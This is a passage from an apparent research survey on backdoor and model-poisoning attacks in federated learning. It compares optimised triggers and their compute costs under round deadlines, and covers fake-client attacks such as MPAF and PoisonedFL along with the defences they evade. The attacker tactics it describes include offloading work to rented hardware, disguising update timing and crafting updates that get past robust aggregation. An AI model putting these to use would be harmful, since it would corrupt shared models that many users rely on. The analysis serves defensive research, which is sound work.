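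They also found that most of the published code adds the trigger after the training software has transformed the image, for example by rescaling its values. This is a mistake because an attacker using the finished model can only alter the original image. Some errors affected attacks without optimised triggers. The experiments for Neurotoxin, which uses a fixed trigger and confines its changes to parameters that benign training rarely alters, used the same data for poisoning and testing.

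Dao and colleagues are more critical in the conference version of the benchmark. They write that such bugs inflated the reported performance of several attacks, and that several popular methods achieve only limited success under standardised settings. They add that most backdoor attacks take too much training time to be safe from a server that enforces time limits.

### What the extra work gains

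The first version of the benchmark compares fixed and optimised triggers under the same conditions. Dao and colleagues gave the attacker 10% of all clients and started the attack after the model had converged. For 300 rounds, any malicious client the server selected submitted an unscaled poisoned update. They used CIFAR-10, with 100 clients and ten selected per round, and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters from 3,550 writers, with 30 clients selected per round. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

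| Dataset and server rule | Fixed trigger | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain average | 58.2% | 96.9% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10, median | 59.5% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Krum | 5.1% | 31.9% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10, robust learning rate | 11.3% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| FEMNIST, plain average | 65.2% | 60.1% | 97.6% |
| FEMNIST, median | 26.4% | 53.7% | 99.8% |
| FEMNIST, Krum | 0.2% | 3.4% | 100.0% |
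| FEMNIST, robust learning rate | 0.2% | 0.2% | 73.9% |

The "robust learning rate" rule reverses the change to any parameter on which too few clients agree about the direction.

On CIFAR-10, A3FL's optimised trigger outperforms a fixed trigger by almost 39 percentage points under plain averaging and about 27 under Krum. Both attacks use the same number of clients and the same number of trigger pixels.

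On FEMNIST with plain averaging, A3FL does slightly worse than the fixed trigger, although it takes several times as much computation. The five-point difference may be chance, since the table gives single values with no measure of spread, but there is no sign of a gain. Dao and colleagues attribute this to the small greyscale images, which leave less room to optimise. The trigger sizes fit this explanation. The attacker can adjust 75 numbers on CIFAR-10, where the trigger has five by five pixels in three colour channels, but only 16 on FEMNIST, where it has four by four pixels in one grey channel. With so few numbers to adjust, there may be no good trigger for the extra computation to find.

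A3FL did better than the fixed trigger on FEMNIST when the server used the median, with 53.7% against 26.4%. How much the extra work helps therefore depends on the defence as well as the data.

IBA's results are the most striking, but they don't isolate the effect of computation, because its generator can change the whole image while the fixed trigger and A3FL are limited to 16 or 25 pixels. Part of IBA's advantage over A3FL may come from this difference. A fair test would let a fixed pattern cover the whole image too, or restrict the generator to a patch.

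IBA and A3FL have nevertheless become standard tests for defences. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark that also covers training without a central server, includes both.

### Better updates or a weakness in the model

The extra computation in A3FL and IBA can make a backdoor trigger more effective without making the malicious updates harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues tested a version of Multi-Krum that is given the number of malicious updates in each round. It removed 83.0% of the malicious updates with a fixed trigger, 84.5% with A3FL and 81.8% with IBA, yet the attacks' success rates were 12.2%, 60.5% and 100% respectively.

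Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they ran attacks against ordinary Krum. The server chose updates from the fixed-trigger attacks more often than updates from the optimised attacks, which it chose only twice. But after it accepted an A3FL update, the attack's success rate quickly rose to 100%.

On FEMNIST, by contrast, Multi-Krum removed 26.3% of the malicious updates with a fixed trigger, 13.9% with A3FL and only 0.2% with IBA. One plausible reason is that teaching the model a trigger it already responds to takes a smaller change, so the update looks more like a benign one. The extra computation may therefore have helped more of the attacker's updates get accepted on this dataset, giving the attacker more weight in the average.

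Some of the success does not come from poisoning, as in Qin and colleagues' runs on an unpoisoned model. Dao and colleagues report that optimised triggers worked on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before the attacker had poisoned anything, which is about the same rate as the fixed trigger achieved after 300 rounds of attack.

A further test on CIFAR-10 supports the same conclusion. BackdoorIndicator, a defence that gives the model an extra task and checks how clients' updates affect it, removed 99.3% of the malicious updates from the IBA attack. With about one malicious client per round, roughly two of 300 poisoned updates got through, yet the trigger still succeeded every time. IBA's trigger generator had apparently learned to fool the model largely without changing it.

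Robust aggregation can't stop an attacker who relies on such a weakness, because there may be no malicious update to reject. To measure what poisoning contributed, researchers should therefore subtract the trigger's success rate on a clean model from its success rate on the poisoned one.

Optimisation can also backfire. BackdoorIndicator removed 66.6% of the malicious updates with a fixed trigger and 93.5% with A3FL, and the success rate fell from 81.6% to 17.2%. It did this partly by removing many benign updates too. In the A3FL test, only 12.9% of the updates it flagged were malicious.

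### How long the gain lasts

An attacker may control its clients for only a short time, so it also matters how long a backdoor survives afterwards. Dao and colleagues continued training for 300 rounds after the attack and counted how many rounds the success rate stayed above 50%. On CIFAR-10 with the median rule, the fixed trigger lasted 6 rounds, A3FL 92 and IBA 299. The difference was small with plain averaging, where the fixed trigger lasted 263 rounds and the other two 299. On FEMNIST with plain averaging, A3FL lasted 40 rounds, fewer than the fixed trigger's 48.

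To test which part of A3FL's computation produces this durability, Zhang and colleagues ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with and without the resistant copy, using 20 malicious clients out of 100 and plain averaging. Both versions succeeded 100% of the time when the attack ended. After another 500 rounds of training, the full attack still succeeded 97.66% of the time and the version without the copy 93.35%. After 1,000 rounds, the rates were 84.65% and 69.01%.

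Leaving out the copy would cut the extra work in the example from 300 pairs of passes to 100. In this test, an attacker who needs the backdoor only briefly could leave it out and lose nothing. The copy might matter more with fewer malicious clients, but Zhang and colleagues found that changing its weight in the objective, even to zero, only slightly affected success during the attack.

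## Whether weak devices can run costly attacks before the round deadline

A better trigger helps an attacker only if the update reaches the server before the round deadline. In the worked example of a client with 500 examples, the four optimised attacks required 7 to 20 times as much work as a benign client does. A phone that is still computing its trigger at the deadline contributes nothing to the round, but an attacker who rents a processor may finish in time.

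### How servers treat slow clients

*FedGrad* (2023) presents a backdoor defence for systems in which the server compares updates only after all the clients have finished training. A costly attack can't finish too late for such a round, but it can delay the other clients. A benign phone that loses its connection can also delay them, so waiting for every client is impractical with phones.

A server can set a round deadline and ignore any update that arrives later. It can also select more clients than it needs, which is called over-selection. Suppose the server wants ten updates, selects 13 clients and closes the round as soon as ten have replied. If the tenth client finishes after 130 seconds and the last three after 160, 200 and 400 seconds, the round closes at 130 seconds and the server discards the last three updates. With a deadline of 180 seconds, it would discard the 160-second update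 even though that client met the deadline.

Over-selection makes an attack harder to plan because the cut-off depends on how fast the other clients are. In the example, a malicious client that takes 160 seconds meets the official deadline but still misses the round. An attacker who can't predict the cut-off has to leave a wide margin and so do less computation. Attackers with fast hardware are less affected, and dropping slow benign clients can raise these attackers' share of the average.

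Simulations easily miss all this, because a simulated client is late only if the software makes it late. Dao and colleagues therefore let users of their benchmark limit client training time, and the benchmark tracks the time and resources each client uses. They argue that an attack has to stay viable when the server imposes timeouts, since real systems train for many rounds on small devices.

### The feasibility condition

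Let $W$ be the number of operations in the attack, including the client's ordinary training, and $s$ the number of operations the device completes per second. If sending and receiving take $t_{\text{comm}}$ seconds and the deadline is $D$ seconds, the attack is feasible when

$$\frac{W}{s} + t_{\text{comm}} \le D .$$

If normal training takes the same device $t_b$ seconds, the attack may cost at most

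$$r_{\max} = \frac{D - t_{\text{comm}}}{t_b}$$

times normal work. For a phone that trains in 60 seconds under a 180-second deadline, and ignoring communication, $r_{\max}$ is 3. A device ten times faster trains in 6 seconds, so it has room for 30 times normal work.

Communication time lowers both limits. A model with 10 million parameters, stored as 32-bit numbers, takes up 40 megabytes. Downloading it at 40 megabits per second takes 8 seconds, and uploading the result at 10 megabits per second takes 32 seconds. That leaves 140 seconds for computation, so the phone can do 2.3 times the normal work and the faster device 23.3 times.

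The next table applies these figures to the earlier example, in which the client trains for two epochs and each optimised attack takes 100 trigger or generator steps. The last column shows how fast a device must be relative to the phone to finish computing within the 140 seconds.

| Attack | Multiple of benign work | Computing time on the phone | Speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 1 | 60 s | 0.4 times the phone's |
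| F3BA | 7.25 | 435 s | 3.1 times |
| IBA | 10.4 | 623 s | 4.4 times |
| A3FL | 19.75 | 1,185 s | 8.5 times |
| DOPA | 20.3 | 1,219 s | 8.7 times |

The phone in the table can't run any of the four optimised attacks before the deadline, but the device that is ten times faster can run all of them. Zanella and colleagues found that the top tier of phones scored about four times as high as the bottom tier on a processor benchmark. If training speed follows that score and the phone in the table is a bottom-tier one, a top-tier phone could run F3BA in time but not the other three.

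The example supports the conclusion of Dao and colleagues that most backdoor attacks take too long when the server sets time limits, but only for attackers who use the same kind of device as everyone else. Whether an attack takes too long depends on the device's speed and the deadline, so an attacker with much faster hardware may still finish in time.

The example may also understate how long the attacks take, since 100 steps is an assumption. Qin and colleagues needed 61 seconds per round to compute DOPA's trigger on a desktop graphics card, and they report that A3FL takes 2.9 times as long on CIFAR-10. If both figures describe the same test, A3FL's trigger takes about 177 seconds on hardware much faster than a phone, which is nearly all of a 180-second deadline.

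Other attacks come closer to fitting within the deadline. The sunglasses backdoor of Herath and colleagues took 2.1 times as long as benign training on one processor and 2.7 times as long on another. Both ratios are near the phone's limit of 2.3.

Clients with more data can also finish an attack before the deadline more easily, if the deadline allows for their longer training. A hospital with 5,000 examples takes 158 training steps, so A3FL's 300 extra pairs of forward and backward passes raise its work to only 2.9 times the normal amount. If the deadline is three times the hospital's normal training time and communication is fast, the hospital can run A3FL on its ordinary machines.

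Memory also limits which attacks a weak device can run. DOPA's three copies of a 10-million-parameter model take 120 megabytes, which fits in a modern phone's spare memory. Three copies of the 86-million-parameter image model that Geimer and colleagues used would take about one gigabyte, on top of the memory needed for training. The attacker can keep the copies in storage and load them one at a time, but loading them leaves less time before the deadline.

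A weak attacker can also run a shorter trigger search. After the phone's 60 seconds of ordinary training, 80 seconds remain before the deadline, enough for about 21 pairs of passes. That allows seven trigger steps of A3FL, or 21 if the attacker leaves out the resistant copy. Zhang and colleagues optimised the trigger for 40 epochs, so a search this short would probably find a much weaker trigger.

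### Training until the attack works

IBA is harder to fit into a round because its clients train the trigger generator until it reaches a success threshold, so the number of steps isn't fixed in advance. It depends on the current model, the client's data and how visible the trigger is allowed to be. A generator that needs 20 steps in one round might need 200 in another. In the phone example, a generator step takes one and a half times as long as a training step, or about 5.6 seconds, so the 80 spare seconds allow 14 steps. A client that needs more steps misses the deadline, and one whose generator can't reach the threshold never finishes.

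If the server waits for every client, the same rule delays the whole round. The delay also varies between malicious clients, because a slow device takes longer on every step.

The attacker could replace the threshold with a timer and submit whatever it has when time runs out. It could also start from the previous round's generator, which may need only small corrections if the shared model has changed little. Both changes are easy to make, so the threshold is a weakness of IBA's design more than a limit on generator-based attacks. With a timer, however, the attacker can no longer guarantee that the trigger works before the client submits its update, and a weak phone would have little time to improve a poor generator.

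### One client computes the trigger for the others

One malicious client can compute the trigger, as in A3FL, or train the generator, as in IBA, and share it with the others so that they don't have to repeat the work. Dao and colleagues object that this coordination adds communication.

A small patch contains a negligible amount of data. A trigger of five by five pixels in three colours is 75 numbers, or 300 bytes. But a generator is a neural network, and one with 5 million parameters would take 16 seconds to upload at 10 megabits per second.

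Waiting for the trigger causes the larger delay. A device ten times as fast as the phone would compute the A3FL trigger in 112.5 seconds and finish its own training in another 6. A phone that waits for the trigger still needs 60 seconds to train with it, for a total of 172.5 seconds, or 212.5 with communication. The phone therefore misses the 180-second deadline, which the fast device meets. For the phone to finish on time, the faster device would have to be about 14 times as fast as the phone, compared with 8.5 times to run the attack for itself.

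The phone could start training on clean examples while it waits, but that would leave fewer steps to teach the model the trigger. It could also reuse a trigger from an earlier round, which avoids the wait but may suit the current model less well.

A3FL randomly chooses which malicious client computes the trigger. This is a poor rule when devices differ in speed, because it may choose the slowest phone. The attacker can instead choose the fastest client in rounds when the server has selected it. If the server has selected only one malicious client, that client must compute the trigger itself.

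Published success rates for shared triggers may not include these delays. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, malicious clients share resources through a simulation component that synchronises them across processes. On real phones, malicious clients would need a working connection to each other during the round to do the same.

### Working between rounds

A client can also keep computing when it isn't taking part in a round. If the server selects ten of 100 clients per round, each client waits ten rounds on average between selections. With 180-second rounds, that is 30 minutes, of which 27 remain after the client's own round. The phone needs 1,125 seconds (about 19 minutes) for the extra work in A3FL, so it could often have a trigger ready before the server selects it again.

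This requires the attacker to control the phone outside training hours, and the owner may notice the heat or the battery drain. The attacker also cannot predict when the server will select the client again, and one time in ten it does so in the next round.

The trigger will also be out of date, because the server has changed the model several times since the client received the copy it used to compute the trigger. This matters more when the model is changing quickly. In the CIFAR-10 test with the median rule, A3FL's backdoor lasted 92 rounds after the attack ended, so ten rounds of change may not ruin a trigger. But the model had already learned that trigger from 300 rounds of poisoning, and a stale trigger may do worse at the start of an attack.

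The server's learning rate, which sets how far each round's average update moves the shared model, probably matters too. Dao and colleagues found that a fixed-trigger backdoor took longer to build up and lasted longer at a low rate of 0.1 than at higher rates. They recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6. A higher rate would presumably also make old triggers lose effectiveness sooner.

Hospitals that take part in every round have much less time between rounds. A fast hospital may sit idle until the slowest one finishes, but the server's work adds little time. Dao and colleagues measured aggregation times between 0.33 and 0.58 seconds for eight rules on FEMNIST.

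### Offloading the work to a faster machine

With offloading, a hijacked phone only relays data, and a rented processor computes the update. Suppose the processor is 50 times as fast as the phone. The phone downloads the model in 8 seconds and forwards it to the processor in 32. The processor runs A3FL in 24 seconds. The phone then receives the finished update in 8 seconds and uploads it to the server in 32. This takes 104 seconds in total, compared with 1,225 if the phone did everything itself.

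The processor also needs training data, but the attacker can copy it once, before the round. Five hundred CIFAR-10 images take up about 1.5 megabytes.

This arrangement fails on slow connections. If the phone uploads at 4 megabits per second, each upload takes 80 seconds. A benign phone with that connection uploads once and still finishes in 148 seconds. The offloading phone uploads twice, and its transfers alone take 176 seconds. With a rented processor 50 times faster than the phone, it misses the deadline by 20 seconds, and even an infinitely fast processor would leave it only 4 seconds to spare.

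The attacker may be able to avoid the second upload. All the clients in a round receive the same shared model, so if the server has also selected a malicious client with a fast connection, that client can forward the model for the other malicious clients. If the attacker can copy the phone's login credentials to the rented machine, the machine can communicate with the server directly, without using the phone's connection. The server could prevent this by checking that it is connected to a genuine phone.

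One processor can also become a bottleneck. If the server selects five of the attacker's phones at once and the processor runs A3FL separately for each, the computation takes about 119 seconds. Transfers add 80 seconds, so the last phone would finish after 199 seconds. Sharing one trigger among the five phones cuts the computation to under 30 seconds, because the processor optimises the trigger only once and each client's ordinary training takes 1.2 seconds. Offloading also solves the waiting problem in this case, since the weak phones no longer train.

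### Matching the attack to each device

An attacker whose devices differ can also give each one a different amount of work. *CASBA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to extend the Shadow Backdoor Attack, in which a main attacker plants the whole trigger and "shadow" attackers plant parts of it.

Before the attack, every malicious client goes through two rounds of trial training, and the attacker measures its computation and communication times. A client that takes $t_i$ seconds gets the score

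$$\text{score}_i = 100\left(1 - \frac{t_i - t_{\min}}{t_{\max} - t_{\min}}\right),$$

where $t_{\min}$ and $t_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest times observed. If three clients take 60, 120 and 180 seconds, they score 100, 50 and 0. Clients with high scores get the more intensive attack tasks and clients with low scores get lighter ones. If a client has a slow connection, it sends only those parameter changes that exceed a set size.

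The malicious clients put the triggers on artificial images and leave their real photographs unchanged. The artificial images come from a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that learn to produce realistic images by competing with each other. This network is trained for 30 epochs in advance, and the malicious clients then fine-tune it together.

Wu and colleagues tested the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with five malicious clients out of 100. When each malicious client attacked only once, the adaptive attack's success rate was lower than the original attack's, by 2.1% on CIFAR-10 and 1.35% on MNIST. When the clients attacked repeatedly, the two attacks ended with similar success rates. The adaptive attack used 5.8% less graphics memory per training batch on average, with a clear reduction on the weakest devices and a slight increase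 on the strongest.

The lighter tasks have little downside for the attacker, but they also save little. A 5.8% reduction is tiny compared with the gap between real devices. Among the single-board computers that Mohammadi and colleagues tested, the largest had eight times as much memory as the smallest. The 5.8% figure also excludes the image generator, because Wu and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of the tiers. They report that their generator uses 70.56% less memory than one competing design and 58.76% less than another, but an attacker who stamps triggers on existing photographs needs no generator.

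The timing results are weaker evidence still, because Wu and colleagues simulated all the devices on a single NVIDIA A40, a data-centre graphics card. Local training took about the same time on every type of device, and they infer that the method doesn't overburden any of them. But if the reported times are the card's own, similar times mean that the weak devices had about as much work as the strong ones, and a real phone that ran ten times slower would take ten times as long.

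The score also doesn't help a client meet a deadline, because it only compares malicious clients with one another. If five phones take between 600 and 700 seconds and the deadline is 180 seconds, the fastest still scores 100 and gets the heaviest task, although none would finish in time. The attacker would have to compare each client's time with the deadline and reduce the work until the client can finish in time.

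The simulation also gives every device fixed capabilities, while a real phone slows down when it gets hot or its owner opens another app. Most importantly, Wu and colleagues always place one malicious client in the highest performance class, so their tests don't show what an attacker with only weak devices could achieve.

Some of the tests also let malicious clients take part more often than they would under random selection. In one of them, the five malicious clients take part every 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10 rounds respectively, with the strongest device taking part most often. They send 268 malicious updates over 210 rounds, while a server that selected ten of the 100 clients at random each round would accept about 105 from the same five. The comparison with the original attack came out much the same under random selection, so it doesn't depend on this schedule, but a real attacker couldn't choose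 when its strongest device takes part.

Wu and colleagues also report 94.4% success on CIFAR-10 within 30 rounds against FoolsGold, the defence that reduces the influence of similar updates, with two malicious clients in each round. FoolsGold may simply be weak in this setting, since an ordinary fixed trigger also reached 86.5% against it in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues. The high success rate may therefore not be due to the uneven tasks, although they should make the malicious updates less alike.

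### Whether lateness gives an attacker away

If attacks that need a lot of computation make clients late, a server might treat lateness as a sign of an attack, but benign clients with slow devices are also late.

Suppose 10% of clients are malicious and run a computationally heavy attack on ordinary phones, which makes them miss the round deadline 90% of the time. Suppose also that 20% of benign clients miss it because their phones are old or their connections are poor. Among 1,000 selected clients, 90 malicious ones and 180 benign ones would be late. If the server suspected every late client, two thirds of those it suspected would be benign.

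If malicious clients have fast hardware and are late only 5% of the time, 5 of the 185 late clients would be malicious. That is 2.7%, compared with 10% of all clients, so lateness would be weak evidence that a client is benign.

A server could instead compare each client with its own past. A phone that usually takes 60 seconds and suddenly takes 150 is more suspicious than one that always takes 150. This might catch a phone that an attacker takes over halfway through training, but it wouldn't catch a fake client that has been slow since it joined. A benign phone can also slow down suddenly, for example when it has collected more data or moved to a worse network.

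Comparing clients with the same kind of hardware would remove some of the variation in timing, but even identical machines take different times when they hold different amounts of data. The server would also need to know each client's actual hardware, because an attacker with a rented processor could claim to be using an old phone and spend the extra time on its attack.

Attackers can also delay their updates. A client that finishes in 10 seconds can wait another 50 and look like an ordinary phone. Waiting also hides the speed of crude attacks, such as sending random numbers, which would otherwise arrive suspiciously early. Only attackers with no time to spare can't disguise their timing, and the server discards their updates if they miss the deadline.

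## Whether an attacker gains weight by controlling more clients

An update that arrives before the deadline still comes from only one client. If the server draws clients at random and weights them equally, an attacker who controls $m$ of $N$ clients can expect this share of the average:

$$\frac{m}{N} .$$

Faster hardware can therefore raise the share only if the attacker can use it to control more clients.

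Each extra client an attacker controls adds about the same amount of weight under a plain average. The gain can be steeper under a robust rule, because the rule's guarantee holds only up to a certain number of malicious updates. Krum's proof, for example, covers at most three malicious updates out of ten. If each round draws ten clients at random from a large federation, doubling the share of malicious clients from 10% to 20% raises the chance of drawing four or more of them from 1.3% to 12.1%.

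### Four attackers compared with one

In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), published in 2020, four malicious clients each plant one piece of a trigger. The attack did better than a single client planting the whole trigger, and later researchers attributed this to splitting the trigger. But four clients also submit four times as many updates as one. Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of backdoor attacks by several clients and found none that compared a split trigger with a whole one planted by the same attackers. They then ran that comparison in 875 training runs, 20 of which failed to finish.

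Their experiment has four main versions, or arms:

- One attacker plants the whole trigger.
- Four attackers each plant the whole trigger.
- Four attackers each plant a different quarter of it.
- Four attackers each plant two neighbouring quarters, so that the pieces overlap.

For a given random seed, all arms use the same clients, data and random draws. Comparing the first two arms gives the effect of adding attackers, and comparing the second and third gives the effect of splitting the trigger. Over the attack, one attacker submits about 20 updates, and four submit about 80 in total.

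The table shows mean attack success rates over five seeds at the end of the attack, with plain averaging. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing. The "simple" networks have only fully connected layers, and the others are convolutional networks, which suit images better.

| Dataset and model | One attacker, whole trigger | Four attackers, whole trigger | Four attackers, a quarter each |
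|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple | 86.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 41.5% | 92.0% | 36.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, simple | 63.9% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 29.9% | 94.4% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5% | 87.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3% | 81.1% | 75.4% |

Lian and colleagues measured the effect of adding attackers in 30 cases, which differ in dataset, model, number of attackers, how the attackers take part and when the effect was measured. Adding attackers raised the success rate for every seed in all 30 cases, and the average gain per case ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. The largest gain came from a test with 14 attackers instead of one. With four attackers, the largest gain was 64.6 points.

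Splitting the trigger made much less difference. The two apparent exceptions, the low figures in the table's last column, arose because Lian and colleagues chose the number of training passes that suited the whole trigger, and two passes were too few for the quarters. With six passes for both, the split trigger did slightly better than the whole one on both datasets. When the number of passes was tuned to the same extent for both triggers, splitting changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points, depending largely on where the pieces were. Splitting helped on colour and greyscale CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs when the pieces were in the four corners of the image, but not when they were close together, as in the original attack.

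The overlapping pieces were useful for their durability. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, they still worked on 56.6% of test images after 100 rounds without any attack, compared with 43.6% for separate quarters and 53.2% for the whole trigger. An attacker could therefore get about the same durability as with the whole trigger from half as many trigger pixels.

### More clients or more updates

Four attackers also do four times as much training as one, so the extra computation might explain part of the gain. The preparatory runs suggest it explains only a small part. With four attackers on CIFAR-10, tripling the number of passes raised the success rate by 11 points, while going from one attacker to four raised it by 35.5 points with the number of passes unchanged. The comparison is rough because the two gains start from different success rates and the first comes from a single seed.

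Lian and colleagues also separated the effect of the number of attackers from that of the number of updates. They recreated a version of the original attack in which malicious clients scale up their updates and submit them in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. They compared four attackers that each submitted one update with a single attacker that submitted all four, both using the whole trigger. Right after the last malicious update, the single attacker was 3.5 points ahead. After 100 rounds of benign training, it was 6.1 points behind, and an attacker that submitted only once was 22.8 points behind. Most of the advantage therefore came from the number of malicious updates, and much less from the number of clients sending them.

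An attacker usually has to control more clients to submit more updates. If the server randomly selects ten of 100 clients per round, one malicious client needs about 40 rounds to submit four updates, and four malicious clients need about ten. The exception is when the server lets fast clients submit more often.

Lian and colleagues used fixed triggers, so their results don't show how many extra clients an optimised trigger could replace. They also didn't tune the number of passes for the single attacker, which might have done somewhat better with more training. They did test the single attacker with their own version of Neurotoxin, a more sophisticated method. This did worse than the plain attack, but they warn that their version may be weaker than the original.

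They also did not test a single attacker against robust aggregation, so the gain from adding attackers is known only for plain averaging. The gain may be much smaller when the server rejects most malicious updates. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the success rate of four attackers with the whole trigger fell from 87.0% to 9.4% under Multi-Krum and to 20.6% under FLTrust.

### Taking over clients or creating fake ones

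A compromised client gives the attacker more weight than a fake one, because taking it over also removes a benign client. In a federation of 1,200 clients, an attacker who wants 20% of the expected weight has to compromise 240 of them or add 300 fake ones. To get half the weight, the attacker has to compromise 600 or add 1,200.

Compromised clients also cost more than emulated ones. Instead of defeating each device's anti-malware software, an attacker can buy access to devices that someone else has already hacked, but *MPAF* points out that this is expensive on a large scale and that the attacker still has to avoid setting off alarms on them. An attacker has full control of an emulated phone from the start.

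*Fake or Compromised?* describes two lines of research that have diverged because of this difference. One usually assumes that the attacker compromises under 1% of genuine clients, and the other that more than 10% of clients are fake. An attacker who compromises genuine clients also knows more, because they can use the clients' data to work out what a benign update looks like, whereas a fake client receives only the shared model.

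### Attacks that need no genuine data

MPAF, the untargeted attack introduced in the paper of that name, uses only the shared model. The attacker picks a useless model $w'$, for example one with random parameters. In every round, each selected fake client sends

$$g^t = \lambda\,(w' - w^t),$$

where $w^t$ is the current shared model and $\lambda$ is a large number. The update pulls the shared model towards the useless one.

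Computing a fake update in MPAF takes one subtraction and one multiplication per parameter. Training a fully connected network takes about six operations per parameter for each example, so a client that makes two passes over 500 examples does about 3,000 times as much work. All the fake clients can also send the same update, so the attacker only has to compute it once.

Bandwidth is more likely to limit the attack. If the server selects 24 of the fake clients in one round and the model is 40 megabytes, the attacker has to upload 960 megabytes. That takes almost 13 minutes at 10 megabits per second and 77 seconds at 100. Only the faster connection would meet the 180-second deadline from the earlier example.

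On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, MPAF reduced the model's accuracy by 32% with 10% fake clients. The server used the trimmed mean and knew how many fake clients were in each round, so it could discard the right number of extreme values.

Other defences stop MPAF more effectively. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* attributes this partly to the attack undoing its own work. On MNIST, more than 35% of the parameters in MPAF's updates changed direction from one round to the next, so the attacker kept pushing a parameter up and then down again. The paper proposes PoisonedFL, which always pushes each parameter in the same direction:

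$$g^t = \lambda^t\, v^t \odot s .$$

The vector $s$ contains a random +1 or −1 for each parameter, which the attacker chooses once and keeps. The vector $v^t$ sets the relative sizes of the changes, $\lambda^t$ sets their overall size, and $\odot$ means multiplying the vectors entry by entry. In each round, the attacker works as follows:

1. It takes the last change in the shared model and subtracts an estimate of its own contribution. What remains shows roughly how much benign clients are changing each parameter, and the attacker copies these relative sizes in $v^t$.
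2. It checks whether the shared model has moved in the direction of $s$ over the past 50 rounds. If the match is no better than chance, the server has probably been rejecting the updates.
3. It sets $\lambda^t$ as a multiple of the last change in the shared model. The multiple starts at 8, and the attacker reduces it by 30% whenever the check fails, until it reaches a minimum of 0.5.

The attacker needs no training data and doesn't have to know which defence the server uses. The attack still takes only a few operations per parameter.

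The main tests use 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, so the attacker has 16.7% of the expected weight. The server selects 10% of all clients per round. The table shows how often the final model misclassified handwritten digits from MNIST, a task on which random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

| Server rule | No attack | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
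| Multi-Krum | 2.1% | 2.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 4.7% | 8.7% | 86.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| Norm clipping | 2.3% | 31.0% | 90.3% |
| FLTrust | 3.4% | 3.4% | 88.7% |

Both attackers have the same number of fake clients and do very little computation, yet under Multi-Krum and FLTrust one attack fails and the other ruins the model. The difference comes from how the updates are designed. A server operator therefore can't assume that an attacker with a small share of the weight and little computation is harmless.

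PoisonedFL worked less well in some settings. On Purchase, it raised the error rate only from 12.3% to 28.1% against FLAME, a defence that groups clients by similarity and removes suspicious groups. The number of fake clients also mattered. On CIFAR-10, 60 fake clients were enough to defeat six of the eight defences tested, but not Multi-Krum or FLAME.

One of the six was FLCert, which has a mathematical guarantee against a limited number of malicious clients. The server divides the clients into groups, trains a separate model with each group and lets the models vote. These tests used ten groups, so six malicious clients in six different groups could be enough to win the vote. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an attacker who can register hundreds of fake clients.

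PoisonedFL also needs a lot of time. The MNIST training ran for 6,000 rounds with about 24 fake clients selected in each, or about 144,000 malicious updates in total. The operator of a real system would probably notice the model getting worse long before the end, though a backdoor would be harder to notice.

### Generating data instead of compromising more clients

Many stronger attacks start from an estimate of the benign updates, which an attacker with only fake clients doesn't have. Such an attacker could get one by reconstructing training data from the shared model, an approach that *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* tests on MNIST. The attacker watches 40 rounds of normal training, generates artificial digits that would explain how the model changed, and gives 50 of them to each fake client. The artificial digits were fairly good imitations, since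 a classifier trained only on them misclassified 9.9% of genuine digits.

The fake clients then used these digits in an older attack, Min-Max. Min-Max makes the malicious update as harmful as possible while keeping its distance from every benign update within the largest distance between any two benign updates. Against the trimmed mean, the model's error rate was 5.4% with artificial data and 5.7% when the attacker could see every benign update. Against FLTrust, the rates were 3.7% and 12.6%, compared with 3.4% without any attack. Computation therefore made up for almost all of the attacker's missing knowledge against the trimmed mean, but almost none of it against FLTrust.

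*Fake or Compromised?* proposes a hybrid attacker who compromises a few genuine clients and adds many fake ones. The attacker collects the data on the compromised clients and uses them to train a generative model, which produces similar artificial data. The main version uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic images step by step. The attacker then trains on the artificial data to estimate the average benign update $\bar g$, and all the malicious clients send

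$$g = \bar g + \gamma\,\omega ,$$

where $\omega$ is a harmful direction. The attacker looks for the largest $\gamma$ that still gets past the server's aggregation rule.

The generator gives the attacker a better estimate of $\bar g$, which would otherwise require compromising more devices. Most of the extra computation goes into training the generator, which the attacker can do in advance. However, the fake clients still provide most of the attacker's weight, and generating more data does not add clients.

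The paper reports that hybrid attackers fall between the two extremes in cost and effect, and that the diffusion model led to more damaging updates than a generative adversarial network. It suggests that hybrid attackers might target internet-connected cameras or routers, since criminals already sell access to hacked devices.

The quality of the artificial data depends on the data held by the few clients that the attacker has compromised. A generator trained on the handwriting of five people can produce thousands of new characters, but it can't reproduce how everyone else writes. The method should therefore work best when clients hold similar data. Otherwise, the attacker may still have to compromise more of them.

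### Keeping fake clients out

MPAF and PoisonedFL both depend on the server accepting large numbers of fake clients. The tests start with the fake clients already registered, so they don't show how many of them an ordinary registration check would have stopped.

Researchers disagree about how easily an attacker could add fake clients to a deployed system. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* says that an attacker could use emulated phones to join, for example, Google's next-word prediction on Android. *Fake or Compromised?* argues that nobody can add large numbers of fake clients to Google's keyboard or Apple's Siri because both are protected against them, and that applications built on other companies' software are more likely targets. Both papers use simulated clients in their experiments, so the results can't show which view is right.

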